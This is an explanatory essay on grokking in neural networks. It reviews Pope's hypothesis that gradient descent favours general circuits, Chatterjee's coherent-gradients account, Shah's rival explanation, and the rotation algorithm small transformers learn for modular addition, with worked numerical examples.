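# Does gradient descent prefer general circuits? The evidence from grokking and what it implies for generalisation

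## What is grokking, and what is a circuit?

In grokking, a neural network first learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly while doing little better than chance on new ones, and then, after much more training, becomes accurate on the new ones too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, using a verb from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something thoroughly. The effect drew attention because networks usually fit the examples and find the rule behind them at about the same time. Weeks later, Pope (2022) suggested in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that grokking happens because gradient descent, the standard training method, favours internal mechanisms that give right answers on many examples over mechanisms that serve one example each.

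### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness values of the pixels, uses its parameters to multiply and add them through several layers, and outputs a score for each possible label. The parameters start out random, so the scores do too. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores are right on the training data, a set of examples with known answers.

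The scores are called logits. Taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how bad the answers are. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. If the correct answer has logit 2, the loss is 0.41. Doubling all three logits raises that answer's probability to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14, although the top-scoring answer is the same. So a network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by producing larger logits, and training keeps changing the parameters after accuracy has reached 100%.

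Gradient descent makes these changes. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Each training step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the training data, so each step takes less computation but is noisier. Adam, a popular variant, also adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

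Researchers reduce a network's loss on the training data so that it will also do well on new examples. To test whether it does, they hold back some examples as test data (or validation data) and never train on them. A network that does well on the held-back examples generalises. One that does well on the training data but badly on the held-back examples has overfitted. In the extreme case it has memorised, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes as the rote storage of specific training data.

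The traditional remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a general word for measures that keep a model from fitting its data too freely. Weight decay is the measure that matters most for grokking. It penalises the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters (two parameters of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5), by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

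Here α sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, each step shrinks every parameter by a small fraction unless the training examples push it back up. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a balance between cross-entropy, which rewards larger logits that normally require larger parameters, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

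### The random-label puzzle

Textbook statistics links overfitting to capacity, the range of patterns that a model can represent. A model with more parameters than training examples can store each example separately, and would be expected to do so. Large networks have enough parameters to do this, yet they still generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this conflict with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained the same networks with the same settings.

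The networks fitted the random labels. Without regularisation, a small version of the Inception image classifier, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy on the true labels. With random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Networks could also fit labels to images of pure noise.

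Regularisation does not remove the puzzle. Weight decay and random cropping of the images together helped the small Inception network, raising its test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, but it already generalised well without them. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. AlexNet, an older design, was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 when trained with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

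Fitting the training data therefore cannot explain success on new data, because the same network also fits random labels, from which there is nothing to learn. A practical limit to simple functions cannot explain it either, because networks with that limit would have failed to fit the random labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. A large network has many parameter settings that fit the same training set, some of them useless on new inputs, and training on real labels tends to reach a useful one. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit equally well. Pope's hypothesis is about where part of that bias comes from.

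### The grokking experiments

This bias is hard to study with photographs, because nobody can write down the rule that makes a picture a picture of a cat. Power and colleagues at OpenAI used tasks with a known rule. Each dataset was the table of a binary operation, which takes two symbols and returns a third. Their best-known case is division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock, and a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which equals 1 modulo 97. Without division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries.

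The network trained on a random part of the table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, with nothing in the input to indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out that such tables are also finite, so an experimenter can check every held-out entry.

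The network was a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the input) and about 400,000 parameters, excluding those that encode the symbols. Only the answer in each equation counted towards the loss.

For the division run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for a million steps, using Adam without weight decay. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it began to fall. Anyone who had stopped at step 10,000, which would ordinarily be more than long enough, would have concluded that the network had memorised its half of the table and learned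 nothing else. The rise in validation accuracy looks abrupt on the published plot because the time axis is logarithmic, but it took up most of the run's steps.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. It was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and validation curves rose closer together. Power and colleagues measured how having less data affected the time to generalise on a different table, for the group S5, in which each entry is the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. When they trained on between 25% and 30% of that table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. Five such cuts would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and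 10,000 steps throughout. Final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of dataset sizes, whereas in most of machine learning a smaller training set lowers it.

The comparison of training methods also used the S5 table, with a budget of 100,000 steps:

- Weight decay had by far the largest effect, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most other changes. Memorising probably takes larger parameters than following a rule, which is the explanation that Varma and colleagues develop.
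- Decay towards the network's initial parameters, instead of towards zero, helped somewhat less.
- Noise helped, whether it came from small random samples of the data or from random disturbances to the parameters.
- The learning rate had to lie within roughly a factor of ten, or generalisation failed.

Some generalisation occurred even with exact gradients over the whole training set and no regularisation, when the training set covered a large share of the table. Together with the division run, this shows that grokking does not strictly require weight decay, although weight decay speeds it up.

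Some rules were easier to learn than others. Operations that do not depend on the order of their inputs, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar operations that do, such as subtraction. The network could also learn a rule that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even. But on the polynomial x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised the training examples and never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table for training. This matters because it shows that training can fail to find a short rule even with nearly all of the data.

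Power and colleagues also gave some of the training equations wrong answers. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy, and up to 1,000 wrong answers made little difference to generalisation, though larger numbers hurt it badly. One network can evidently hold both a rule and a long list of exceptions to it. In a preliminary check on S5, they also found that networks with higher validation accuracy tended to sit in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less (the correlation between sharpness and accuracy was about −0.80). This correlation doesn't establish whether flatness helps to cause generalisation or merely accompanies it.

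Later work has reproduced and qualified these results. For example, all 20 modular-multiplication runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) grokked. But in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that smaller transformers learn modular division with no delay, and that the delay appears consistently only above a certain model size.

### Circuits

Researchers describe what changed inside such a network between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 in terms of "circuits", parts of the network that each do a particular job. The term comes from research on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is something in the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. In the classifier InceptionV1, the researchers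 found units that respond to curves at a given angle. Each of these units receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer below. The weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the unit becomes active when short pieces of curve line up. To check their account of how such a detector works, the researchers used it to set all the detector's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. Higher in the same network, detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue combine into a detector for dog heads.

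*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still describes a circuit as a subgraph whose parts together contribute to some behaviour.

Work on grokking often uses "circuit" more loosely. Varma and colleagues apply it to any internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. Each circuit has its own accuracy and parameter norm, and several can contribute to a network's logits at once. A memorising circuit is correct only on the training data, while a generalising circuit is also correct on unseen inputs. In this view, grokking is a change in which circuit dominates the output, and a network trained on data with 1,000 wrong answers would permanently contain both kinds of circuit.

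The loose usage lets people speak of a "memorising circuit" without having located one. Locating one can be hard, because when units serve several unrelated purposes it is difficult to tell where one circuit stops and the next begins. Olah and colleagues, for example, report a single unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

### Three meanings of "general"

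People call a circuit "general" because it handles many training examples, because it gives correct outputs on new inputs, or because it is simple. These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse, but a toy example can separate them.

Addition modulo 10 means adding two digits and keeping only the last digit of the total. The table has 100 entries. Suppose the training set consists of exactly the 55 pairs whose total is 9 or less, so the 45 pairs whose total is 10 or more are all new. Five possible circuits compare as follows.

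| Circuit | Training examples it gets right (of 55) | New inputs it gets right (of 45) | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the digits and keep the last digit of the total | 55 | 45 | Yes |
| Add the digits, but answer 9 whenever the total is above 9 | 55 | 0 | Yes |
| Look up the answer in a stored list of the 55 training pairs | 55 | 0 | No |
| Look up the answer in a stored list of all 100 pairs | 55 | 45 | No |
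| If the second digit is 9, answer with the digit before the first one (9 if the first is 0) | 1 | 9 | Yes |

The rule that stops at 9 is simple and works on the whole training set, but it fails on every new pair. Only one training example, 0 + 9, supports the rule for pairs that end in 9, yet that rule is right on nine new pairs. The complete list of 100 answers would be right on every new pair, but the training data contain nothing from which to build the 45 entries for those pairs.

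Pope uses "general" only to describe how many training examples a circuit gets right. In this sense, a single mechanism that stores two memorised answers is more general than two mechanisms that store one each, even if all of them are useless on new data. He calls a circuit "shallow" if it serves only one or a few training examples. A circuit can therefore be general without generalising, like the toy rule that stops at 9.

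Simplicity is the hardest of the three properties to define, because it depends on how you measure it. The polynomial that the transformer failed on is short when written out, but evidently not easy for that network to build by gradient descent. Parameter norm is a more natural measure for networks, but it can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. The norm was about 220 and the test error was 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the norm rose to about 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%.

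Some definitions deliberately combine two of the properties. Freeborn, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, counts a pattern in data as real only if it has a description more compact than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. That is a reasonable account of what it takes to understand something, but it would be a poor starting point for testing Pope's hypothesis, which has to explain why training for correct answers on the training set should produce circuits that give correct answers on other data.

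## Why might gradient descent prefer general circuits?

Pope wanted to explain why a grokking network keeps changing when its training loss is already close to zero. He argued that training strengthens a circuit whenever it helps with an example, so a circuit that helps with many examples gains more than a circuit that helps with one. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, had made much the same argument two years earlier, with equations and experiments, to explain why networks generalise at all.

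### Reinforcement, decay and merging

Half of the division table that Power and colleagues used contains 4,656 equations. When a network trains on that half, only one equation reinforces a circuit that stores that equation's answer, while all 4,656 reinforce a circuit that carries out division. Between repetitions of the one equation, updates for the others change the parameters of the circuit that stores its answer and tend to damage it. Pope compares the effect of these other 4,655 equations to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its skill at an old task as it trains on a new one.

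On this view, shallow circuits appear first because they are easier to form, but training maintains them poorly, so general circuits eventually overtake them. Noise and weight decay should speed this up, because they damage all circuits and the general ones recover faster. Power and colleagues found that both help.

Pope illustrates the preference with a transformer that has to memorise two examples, each a pair of inputs and an answer. In each attention head, a query-key circuit determines which inputs the head responds to, and an output-value circuit determines what the head adds to the output. The network could use a separate head for each example, or a single head that responds to either pair of inputs and produces the matching answer. Pope expects training to favour the single head because both examples reinforce it, whereas only one example reinforces each separate head.

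Both arrangements merely memorise, as he stresses, so a preference for the single head is not yet a preference for generalising.

Merging is supposed to close that gap. Shallow circuits combine into progressively broader ones, until a circuit can give more right answers only by computing the rule behind the data. Pope expects to find a collection of circuits midway through grokking, each correct on its own part of the table. For addition modulo 97, a circuit that just adds the two numbers is right whenever the total is below 97, including on pairs outside the training set, and one that also subtracts 97 is right on all the other pairs.

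This last step is the weakest. In the toy table of single-digit sums above, the rule that stops at 9 and proper addition are both right on all 55 training examples. Training reinforces them equally often, so the number of reinforcements cannot explain why a network would learn one rather than the other.

Pope thought he could see mergers in a plot from a replication of the grokking experiments, where the training and validation losses spike sharply at the same moments. He read each spike as a general circuit taking over from several shallow ones. He was unsure why this would raise the loss, but guessed that the new circuit and some of the old ones temporarily contribute to the same answer and interfere with each other. Instability in the optimiser (the "slingshots" discussed below) can also produce spikes, so the plot does not confirm his reading.

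He had run no experiment when he published the post, and described the hypothesis as probably true but unconfirmed. Two weeks later, in an answer to Vivek Hebbar's question *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (2022), he recommended the post while noting that he was not certain it was correct. He did propose two tests, both based on saliency, a score for how much a neuron (a single unit of the network) contributes to a particular output:

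- Record every neuron's saliency for every example on each pass through the data, take each neuron's median, and plot the distribution. While shallow circuits dominate, each neuron should matter for only a few outputs. As general circuits take over, a small group of neurons should come to matter for many outputs, which would give the distribution a longer right tail.
- Delete the most salient neurons at successive points in training. If each circuit comes to handle a larger share of the examples, the deletions should do more and more damage.

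Success in both tests would show that general circuits replace shallow ones, but not that frequent reinforcement is the reason. To test that explanation, Pope suggested finding a general circuit and a set of shallow circuits that make the same predictions, and comparing the updates each receives during training. He did not know how to do this in practice.

### Coherent gradients

Chatterjee came to the idea from decision trees, which classify examples by applying a series of tests to their features. The usual tree-building algorithm splits the training set into groups of similar examples. Where it finds no similarity, it gives each example its own branch. Trees can therefore fit random labels, just as networks can, but nobody finds this mysterious, because the tree for random labels is visibly larger. He proposed that gradient descent also uses common patterns where they exist and fits examples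 one by one where they don't.

In gradient descent, examples affect one another only through the gradient, which is the sum of the gradients for the individual examples. Take two examples, a and b. Suppose there are two equally good ways to improve the network's answer on a. One changes parameters that matter only for a (call this part of the gradient g_a1), and the other changes parameters that also improve the answer on b (g_ab). The same holds for b. The total is

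g = g_a + g_b = g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1

so training changes the parameters that help both examples twice as fast.

A small step lowers the total loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of g, the sum of the per-example gradients. This squared length is the sum of the dot products of all ordered pairs of per-example gradients, including each gradient paired with itself. Suppose there are m examples whose gradients all have the same length. If the examples are unrelated, so that their gradients are at right angles, the dot products between different gradients are zero and the squared length of g is m times that of a single gradient. If the gradients are identical, it is m² times that of a single gradient. With 100 examples, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

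The formula also reveals a gap in Pope's argument. Gradients from different examples add up only where they push the parameters in the same direction, so a circuit needs more than being useful for many examples. If one attention head stores two unrelated answers, the two examples may push its parameters in unrelated or even opposite directions, and the head then gains little over two separate heads. Similarly, an update for one example makes another example's circuit decay only if it moves that circuit's parameters in a harmful direction. The case for a preference is therefore stronger for a rule that many examples share than for a circuit that stores several memorised answers.

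Chatterjee argues that a shared direction also helps on new data because it makes learning stable, meaning that the result depends little on any single training example. Removing one example makes little difference to a direction that many examples support, but it removes a direction that only that example supports. Learning theory links stability to generalisation because a new example from the same source is like a training example that was left out of the training set. This argument does not cover new examples from a different source, such as the sums above 9 in the toy table.

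### A worked example

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A model has 100 training examples, one shared weight w0, and a private weight wi for each example i. The logit for example i is w0 + wi, the target is 1, and all weights start at zero. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

loss = ½ × the sum over all i of (1 − w0 − wi)²

At the start, the error on every example is 1. Each private weight gets a push of 1 from its own example, while the shared weight gets a push of 1 from each of the 100 examples, or 100 in total. The errors stay equal as they shrink, so the shared weight is always 100 times as large as each private weight. Training ends when w0 + wi = 1, with the shared weight w0 at 0.990 and each private weight wi at 0.0099.

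| Solution | Shared weight | Each private weight | Parameter norm | Logit on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights only | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared weight only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

All three solutions fit the training data perfectly. A new example has a private weight that training never touched, so its logit comes from the shared weight alone. Gradient descent could have memorised everything with private weights, but it put nearly all of its solution in the shared weight. If half of the targets were −1 instead of 1, as with random labels, the updates to the shared weight would cancel out, and the model would have to store all 100 answers in private weights.

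In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) used a similar model with four training examples, in which the shared part of the gradient is four times as strong as each private part. They acknowledge that such models can also be explained by the fact that gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, finds the solution with the smallest parameter norm. They prefer an explanation based on how gradients add up, because gradient descent does not always find the smallest-norm solution in deep networks.

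Unlike a grokking network, which memorises first, the model in this illustration learns the shared pattern first and hardly memorises at all. With a learning rate of 0.001, it gets every error below 0.01 in 44 steps, but would need about 4,600 with private weights alone. Reinforcement by many examples can therefore explain why a network would favour a general circuit, but it doesn't by itself predict grokking. Grokking also requires the general circuit to form slowly, for reasons discussed below, whereas a single weight can grow from the first step.

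What if the same model has already memorised the data? Set every private weight to 1 and the shared weight to 0. All errors are now zero, so the gradient is zero and the model never changes. The shared weight's hundredfold advantage is worthless, because there is nothing to multiply. Now add weight decay with α = 0.01. Each step shrinks the private weights by one part in 100,000, which opens a tiny error on every example, and the shared weight does about 99% of the work of closing it. It reaches about 0.63 after 100,000 steps and 0.97 after 400,000. The error on the training examples stays near 0.0001 the whole time, while the logit on a new example climbs towards 0.99. This looks much like the second half of a grokking run. It takes both of the forces in Pope's account, decay to erode the memorised answers and reinforcement to rebuild them in shared form. (It also fits an explanation in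 terms of efficiency, since the norm falls from 10 to about 1.)

### Experiments on image classifiers

Chatterjee tested the idea indirectly, by making examples less similar, because which examples count as similar depends on the network's parameters and changes during training. He shuffled the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Then he trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units by plain SGD for 100,000 steps, without regularisation. If gradients from similar examples add up, noisier labels should slow learning, and the network should learn correctly labelled images before mislabelled ones.

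Both predictions held. All five networks eventually reached 100% training accuracy, but they generally learned more slowly with more noise. When the labels were mixed, the network learned the correctly labelled images faster. With 25% and 50% noise, the gradient from the correctly labelled images accounted for most of the fall in loss at first, and the gradient from the mislabelled images accounted for most of it after the network had fitted the correct ones. This crossover did not occur with 75% noise, probably because so many images were mislabelled. A comparison that adjusted for the sizes of the two groups still favoured the correctly labelled images over the first ten steps, but he called this result, from a sample of 400 images and 600 weights, only somewhat significant.

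Chatterjee's other experiment provides better evidence about causes, because it changes gradient descent itself. He trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 units each, using a batch of 100 images at each step. For each parameter, he clipped the most extreme per-example gradients in the batch to less extreme values, so that no single image could move the parameter far. If moving in directions that reduce the loss on only a few examples causes memorisation, clipping should reduce it.

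Clipping at least the two highest and two lowest values slowed overfitting and kept training accuracy from exceeding the share of labels that were still correct, which is about 55% in the dataset with 50% noise. With heavy clipping, however, training and test accuracy both peaked and then fell, partly because the clipped steps did not always reduce the loss.

This is good evidence that memorising mislabelled images depends on gradients from a few examples. It is weaker evidence about circuits, since he did not look at any mechanism inside the network. He also got similar results with exact gradients over the full training set, and concluded from them that the noise in SGD isn't essential to generalisation. That counts against any version of Pope's account that requires this noise.

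Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence in larger networks. Their measure can be read as the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps at a given step. It is 1 if every example helps only itself and equals the number of examples if all the gradients are identical. In the illustration above it starts at 50.5, because each example fully helps itself and half-helps the other 99. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet and on a version with random noise in place of the images. On real images, measured over 50,000 examples, coherence started at around 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), stayed around 20 during most of the learning, and returned to around 1 at the end. On noise, the gradients had much less in common.

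With AlexNet the contrast was less clean. Coherence on random data reached a surprisingly high peak, though later in training and lower than on real data. When the researchers looked at each layer separately, they found the expected gap in the first few layers but similar values for real and random data in the higher ones. They blamed the measure, which averages over the whole network. They also proved a bound on the difference between training and test loss that becomes tighter as coherence rises. But the bound is extremely loose, because coherence matters much in it only when nearly all gradients agree. A value of 40 out of 50,000 is less than a thousandth of the maximum. The measurements therefore support a link between shared gradients and generalisation without showing that the link is strong enough to explain how well these networks generalise. (Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in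 *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, propose a related mechanism for language models, discussed below with pretraining.)

### Shah's rival account

Pope knew of only one other explanation of grokking, from Rohin Shah, who later worked on the circuit-efficiency paper with Varma. In a summary of the grokking experiments, Shah suggested that a function that memorises the data perfectly is very complicated, so gradient descent learns it only partly and gives the right answers a probability of, say, 0.95. The generalising function is simpler, so training can easily raise that probability to 0.99. In his account, the network drifts more or less at random through the possible parameter settings after memorising. Once it reaches the generalising function, or something close to it, training quickly raises the probability of the right answers and the network stays there.

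Pope and Shah agree that the network ends up with the general circuit because that circuit can do better on the training data, but they disagree about how it gets there. In Pope's account, the general circuit builds up gradually from narrower ones, while in Shah's, the network finds it by luck and then switches to it.

Pope objected that memorisation seemed easy for a network, which only needs to detect each input and activate a stored answer. He also argued that the switch only looks fast because the time axis is logarithmic. His other objection was that in the replication, validation loss began to fall at around step 13,000, while the lowest values of the training loss stayed flat or even rose until around step 23,000. So whatever caused the generalisation was not lowering the training loss at first.

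In the comments on the post, Shah replied that a stored list is easy for people to understand but still takes many parameters, and only one example reinforces each entry. That could be why memorisation stalls at 0.95. He added that if the memorised answers already had probabilities near 1, the gradients would be near zero and the network would barely change. He conceded that his account did not predict the early fall in validation loss. He thought the account mainly explained what happens from about step 40,000, when validation accuracy starts to rise, and suggested that the earlier loss spikes might be failed attempts to find the general circuit.

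The early fall in validation loss is hard to explain by reinforcement alone, too, because reinforcement works only by lowering the training loss. It is easier to explain if decay also contributes. In the illustration that starts from memorised answers, the error on new examples shrinks while the training error stays flat.

Shah also thought that Pope's mechanism might be how most networks learn. He argued that gradual merging would produce the smooth loss curves seen in language models, so it would be a poor explanation of something as unusual as grokking. Small mathematical tasks may offer only two solutions, memorisation and the true rule, with nothing in between to merge. Pope could therefore be right that gradient descent favours general circuits even if Shah is right about what causes grokking.

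As a test, Shah proposed raising the learning rate a hundredfold once grokking had clearly begun. If the network had already found the general circuit and was slow only because its gradients were small, it might then finish a hundred times sooner. He would not have expected this speedup from a gradual merging process. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried the test on modular addition with his own version of the code. A hundredfold increase ruined the network's accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the grokking phase from about 1,700 steps to about 150. Shah at first took this as fairly strong evidence for his view.

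Then the picture became muddier:

- In Lieberum's run, validation accuracy was already close to 50% when training accuracy reached 100%. Shah pointed out that a network could get there by learning only that x + y equals y + x, if one order was in the training data and the other in the validation data.
- Pope ran a test of his own, in which he raised the learning rate after 1,000 steps. With a fiftyfold increase the network generalised sooner, but with a tenfold increase it never fully generalised. In both runs training accuracy first dropped to the level of validation accuracy, and then the two rose together, at least for a while.
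- On the S5 table, Lieberum found that raising the learning rate never helped.
- On modular division, small increases helped, but so did a higher rate from the very beginning. A fivefold higher rate worked very well from the start, yet switching to it once grokking had begun destroyed the network's progress.

Shah noted that the network in Pope's runs took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover its training accuracy, longer than the 400 or so it had needed to memorise. He concluded that one can't simply multiply the learning rate by ten once grokking starts, which he said "seems like a hit to my story". Pope did not claim the result as support for his own account. He had argued from the outset that faster convergence would support neither account, and he thought the truth was stranger than both. These were quick, informal runs with different tasks and settings, so they are modest evidence against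 a sudden switch and little evidence about whether circuits merge.

### Fading gradients, hard examples and leftover circuits

Shah's remark about small gradients also applies to Pope's account. With cross-entropy, each example pushes up the logit of its correct answer by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability of that answer, so the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Memorisation therefore weakens the signal that is supposed to build the general circuit. But if the gradients of all examples fade equally, the general circuit's relative advantage survives. In the illustration, the shared weight grows 100 times as fast as a private one whether the errors are large or small, so fading gradients slow the process without reversing it. Cross-entropy also always leaves some signal, because the probabilities never reach 1.

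The preference for general circuits can weaken during training when gradients fade faster on some examples than on others. Suppose one of the 100 targets in the illustration is changed to −1. At the start, this odd example accounts for 1% of the loss. The shared weight quickly rises to about 0.98, which nearly eliminates the error on the other 99 examples but almost doubles the error on the odd one, so the odd example now accounts for about 99% of the loss. From then on, training mostly grows the odd example's private weight, so the network memorises the exception after it has learned the rule.

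Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, observed a similar change in a network trained on artificial data with 30 noisy clusters split into two classes. He called an example difficult if its noise made it resemble the wrong class more than its own. The loss on the difficult examples rose during the first few steps, and by around the sixth step they accounted for as much of the total loss as the easy ones. He concluded that the intuition behind coherent gradients holds only at the very beginning of training, when the network still gets most examples wrong.

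But difficult examples may also help the network generalise. When he trained it on data with much less noise, and so fewer difficult examples, test accuracy dropped from 96.1% to between 80% and 84%. He suggests that difficult examples help by pushing individual units to specialise in particular clusters.

Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that examples stop contributing to the gradient once they are fitted, and that the few remaining ones then dominate it. They think this leads to overfitting and is a reason to stop training early. Their theory is therefore hard to reconcile with grokking, which early stopping would prevent. The two might be compatible because the tables in most grokking experiments contain no wrong answers. Every equation that the network hasn't fully fitted still agrees with the rule, so the remaining gradients could keep pointing towards it. This explanation doesn't cover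 ordinary data, in which many of the hard examples are exceptions or errors.

Another objection is that gradient descent may struggle to remove shallow circuits, because it moves in directions that lower the loss, and weakening a shallow circuit raises the loss as long as the circuit helps the network get an example right. One commenter on the post compared this to grains in a metal. A single large crystal would have less energy than many small grains, but the grains may never merge, because the atoms would first have to pass through a state of higher energy. Likewise, changing one multiplication algorithm into another might require passing through versions that get the answers wrong.

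Pope argues that weight decay and the randomness of SGD remove circuits, since both degrade circuits whether or not they are useful. Power and colleagues saw some generalisation without either, but less of it. Pope suspected that imperfect step sizes still disturbed the parameters slightly in those runs, and that a perfectly tuned learning rate for every parameter might prevent grokking, though nobody in the discussion tested this.

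Another commenter answered that a large network has so many parameters that some direction will almost always weaken the shallow circuit and strengthen the general one without raising the loss. Suppose a network contains two complete algorithms that both get the training data right, and its output is *a* times the result of the first plus (1 − *a*) times the result of the second. Moving *a* from 1 to 0 replaces the first algorithm with the second while every training answer stays correct. The first commenter replied that this is pruning rather than merging, because it assumes that the second algorithm already exists. The barrier is therefore a more serious problem for Pope's claim that shallow circuits turn into general ones than for the claim that a general circuit grows beside them and takes over. But a general circuit that grows this way has to form while the memorising circuits already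 give the right answers, which leaves very little gradient to build it.

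## What does a network learn when it groks?

When a small transformer groks addition modulo 113, it learns to place the numbers on circles and add them by rotation. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies this algorithm from the network's parameters and uses it to track the generalising circuit through training. The circuit starts to form thousands of steps before accuracy on new examples jumps. This fits Pope's view that general circuits grow gradually. The evidence is weaker for his further claim that they grow out of mergers between shallow circuits.

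### Adding by rotation

On a clock face for arithmetic modulo 7, each number comes 1/7 of a turn (about 51.4°) after the last, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, so the hand ends up at 1. Since 3 + 5 = 8, which equals 1 modulo 7, adding the angles gives the right answer without a separate step to subtract 7.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. Let P be the modulus and w = 2πk/P the angle between one number and the next. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the hand goes round while you count from 0 to P. The algorithm has four steps:

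1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b.
2. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This step needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs.
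4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies to get the logits.

For 3 + 5 with k = 1, the first identity in step 2 gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623, which is the cosine of 51.4°, as expected. In step 3, answer c scores cos(2πk(8−c)/7). The score is 1 when c is 1 and lower for every other answer.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
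| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With k = 1, the answers 0 and 2 lie next to the right answer, 1, on the circle and score only 0.38 less. With k = 2, the numbers lie in a different order, and the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5. Adding the scores from these two frequencies raises the margin to 1.60, and adding all three raises it to 3.5. If these scores were the logits, the probability of the right answer would be 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with three.

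The problem is far worse modulo 113, because neighbouring numbers are so close together that a single frequency gives the correct answer a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used several frequencies, including 14 and 35. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total is only 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer.

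### The evidence that the network does this

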